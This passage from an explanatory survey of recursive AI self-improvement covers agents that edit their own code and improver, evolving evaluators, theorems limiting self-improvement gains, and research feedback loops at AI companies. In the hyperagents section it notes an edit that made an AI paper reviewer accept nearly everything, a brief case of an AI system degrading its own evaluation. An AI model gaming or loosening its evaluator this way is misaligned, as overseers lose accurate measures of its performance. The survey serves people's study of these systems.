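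In finished searches on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's own score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27 respectively. An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent's whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves five of ten tasks and its two children solve four and three, while agent B solves four and its two children solve seven each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has solved 12 of 30 tasks and B's has solved 18, so the search is more likely to edit B.

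Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid a circular comparison, then checked the pooled estimate in the same way. The correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results counted for more. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's ordinary scores, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.87. The comparison also apparently used agents from each of the three methods' own searches, so differences between the searches may explain part of the gap.

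After 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine had raised its starting agent from 40 to 56.7 per cent on the 60 tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel. The best agent from a longer search scored 40.1 per cent on tasks from a related benchmark that were not used in the search, and its ancestor scored 34.8 per cent.

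Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that a search with exact values for clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources.

Clade metaproductivity is a sensible guide for someone who wants a good final agent, but it measures the performance a lineage reaches, not how much the lineage improves. If one agent scores 60 per cent and all its descendants are exact copies, while another scores 20 per cent and its descendants reach 50, the first has the higher clade metaproductivity even though its lineage never improves.

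### An improver that can edit itself

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the step that diagnoses failures and requests changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable. A *hyperagent* is a single program with one part that does the task and another, the *meta agent*, that edits the whole program, including itself. The language model's weights and the tests stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

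*Improvement@k* measures an improver directly, much as in the compressor example. It is the gain in test performance from a starting agent to the best agent the improver produces in $k$ attempts. The improver stays frozen during the measurement, so the result doesn't reflect any later changes to it.

The main experiment had two tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used rewards for walking, and the final test required a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

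| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Freezing the improver greatly reduced performance on both tasks. The size of the gap on paper decisions is misleading, though, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, while random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early improvement came from learning the format. The full system also had no statistically significant lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine after people adapted that system's fixed instructions to the two tasks.

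A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the improver itself had improved. The researchers gave hyperagents from these runs a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each improver had 50 attempts.

| What the researchers transferred | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

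Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Few of the earlier cases isolate the improver's contribution so clearly. Perry hoped for this kind of transfer from patient to doctor, but his program showed no sign of it. However, the starting agents also scored zero on the new task, again because of the answer format, so part of what transferred may have been the ability to fix formats.

In longer runs, the transferred improvers seem to have worked faster without clearly reaching a higher level. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, searches that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began with the original one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the search started from a good human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

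Some of the evolved improvers had given themselves a log of scores and a written memory. One entry recorded that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept nearly everything, and described a fix. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that records of behaviour help an improver, but nobody removed these features to measure their contribution.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The transfer test compares improvers before and after one period of evolution, so it shows only that the ability to improve grew over that period. Repeating the test at regular intervals during a run would show whether that growth continued.

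### Changing the evaluator during the run

All these comparisons depend on a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

A search for an agent that writes research papers can use an AI reviewer to judge the papers. The search runs in *epochs*, with one reviewer judging every paper in an epoch. Meanwhile, the search develops other reviewers and tests them on papers with known decisions. If one of them does better on those papers than the current reviewer, it takes over at the end of the epoch, and the search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

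The deletion is necessary because reviewers' acceptance rates differ widely. In the final tests, four AI reviewers accepted 1, 10, 12 and 64 per cent of the papers by one baseline writer. The best writer from the new search did better with all four, and the reviewer that had accepted 10 per cent of the baseline's papers accepted 31 per cent of this writer's. If the most lenient reviewer had judged the baseline and this stricter reviewer had judged the new writer, acceptance would have appeared to fall from 64 to 31 per cent.

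When the evaluator changes, the score can drop even if no agent has got worse, and it did drop at several of these changes. A rise is equally hard to interpret if the new evaluator is more lenient. Comparing agents from different epochs requires giving them all the same test.

Iacob and colleagues scored their systems with panels of fixed judges. The best writer from their new search had an average acceptance rate of 40.5 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the baseline. One of the four reviewers came from their own search, but without it the averages were still about 44 and 26 per cent. The result for mathematical proofs was less robust. Their best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without their own grader on the panel, their prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

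Coding has objective tests, so it shows more clearly what an evolving evaluator can add. On the DeepSWE benchmark, a search with a fixed evaluator and one that added an evolving code reviewer found similarly good agents on the same budget. The fixed-evaluator search then found nothing better, while the search with the reviewer kept improving. On separate tasks, the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search scored 75.0 per cent, and the best from the other scored 82.1 per cent. The more successful search had an extra source of judgement, and its coder did not need to be able to simulate itself.

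Testing evaluators against a fixed set of known answers also limits how far they can drift. If each estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within two percentage points of the truth, a replacement can be at most four points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. Writers and provers have no fixed test of their own, so the search can identify only the best ones in each epoch, not the best overall.

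### When gains have to shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, derived a general condition for diminishing returns. Let $V_0$ be the starting quality of a program, $B$ the highest quality possible, and $\eta_t$ the gain that round $t$ is sure to bring on average. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le B - V_0$$

An agent that starts at 40 per cent on a benchmark can gain at most 60 points, so no more than 60 rounds can each guarantee a full point, and the gains must shrink towards zero. Conversely, if every round brings at least some fixed gain, quality will eventually pass any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call these two outcomes a "stationarity dichotomy". On their interpretation, an agent's returns must diminish unless new kinds of change become available to it.

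The proof needs only the limit on quality, however. Without such a limit, a fixed kind of change can bring gains forever, as it does for the agent that keeps adding numbers to its table of primes. With a limit, gains must shrink even if the agent keeps acquiring new kinds of change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is the assumption of a fixed maximum, since an open-ended objective wouldn't have one.

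Whether improvement has a maximum can depend on how it is measured. Suppose an agent's accuracy goes from 90 to 99, 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The gains are 9, 0.9 and 0.09 points, so returns diminish steeply. But the same agent's average number of tasks per mistake goes from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and by that measure each gain is ten times the last. The theorem covers only the first measure.

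The theorem also doesn't imply that the process ends at a suboptimal point, because gains must shrink even when an agent approaches the best possible score.

The paper's experiments don't establish why gains level off. A coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. In later rounds, some versions of the agent were given no information about the previous attempt, some were shown the previous code change, and some were also told which tests still failed. Gains per round shrank towards zero, and the type of feedback made no detectable difference. This contrasts with the experiments in which logs helped, though here the agent was revising a solution, not its own program.

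In 401 real development sessions with AI tools, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before such tools existed. Human programmers can reflect on what they are doing, so a similar decline in an AI system's edits is poor evidence that it lacks introspection.

### When more capacity prevents learning

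A limit on quality makes gains shrink, but unlimited growth can cause a different failure. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change what kinds of rule they can learn. It measures *capacity* by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the available rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels.

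Suppose an agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the examples, its score on them will keep improving until it is perfect, whether or not the agent has learned anything about new cases.

The standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough examples, a learner will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined capacity of all the rules its modifications can lead to has a fixed limit. In their model, an agent changes itself only after proving that the change brings an immediate benefit by its own measure, but a valid proof doesn't protect it if that measure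 is fit to a small sample.

Their remedy is for the agent to accept a change only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The agent can still improve, but only within the capped family of rules. The result concerns a worst-case guarantee, so an agent that loses it may still learn well from the data it encounters.

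Neither theorem involves introspection. Even a program that simulated itself perfectly could gain at most 60 percentage points if it started with a score of 40 per cent. Self-knowledge might help it detect that it was fitting noise, but a fixed cap on its capacity would give the same protection.

### Feedback loops in an AI company

At an AI company, the system that improves includes researchers and computers as well as models. Yampolskiy called this kind of mixed process indirect, and doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the human scientists stayed the same. Recursive gains would nevertheless have their largest effects in this kind of process.

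Cunningham and colleagues model self-improvement as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of the loop depends on *elasticities*, each the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Growth accelerates if, with outside inputs constant, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1 per cent.

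Below that threshold, growth slows but need not stop. Suppose efficiency $A$ starts at 1 and increases at the rate $\sqrt{A}$, an elasticity of 0.5. After ten units of time, $A$ is 36, and its proportional growth rate has fallen from 100 per cent to about 17 per cent per unit of time. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", although $A$ keeps rising without limit.

Their test for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

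$$\text{return to research}\times\text{effect of capability on research}\times\text{effect of algorithms on capability} > 1$$

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The product then passes 1 if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual effect has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

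That makes the product about 0.6. In the model, a loop of that strength multiplies growth from outside inputs by roughly 2.4, but the growth would fade if those inputs stopped increasing.

They stress that the verdict is fragile. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. The effect of capability on research also seems to be increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

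A faster pace of progress is not enough to show sustained improvement. Suppose a company doubles its effective research effort once, and the return to research is 1. Without further feedback, its algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, which puts it about seven and a half months ahead if efficiency normally triples each year. Growth then returns to its old rate. Distinguishing this from self-sustaining acceleration requires tracking the growth rate long enough to see whether it falls back.

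A spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each cost $50 million, and AI keeps halving the cost of one. The total falls from $100 million to $75 million, then $62.5 million, but never below $50 million. Progress may also be confined to narrow skills such as optimising code, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

The figures that companies publish don't establish whether improvement is sustained. Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its production systems as of May 2026, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The first measure can't rise above 100 per cent, and the second doesn't show the value of the code. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers estimated that AI made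 them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The corresponding figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was about four. Cunningham and colleagues consider the sizes of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

Automation and acceleration are also different milestones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. A company could reach that point and still see progress slow if new ideas became harder to find.

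*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that companies publish how much of their research spending goes on staff, experiments and running AI systems, so that the loop can be measured properly. Randomised trials of how much productivity rises with each increase in capability would be better still. The paper also includes the delay before a more capable model makes research more productive, so a loop could strengthen some time before anyone sees faster progress.
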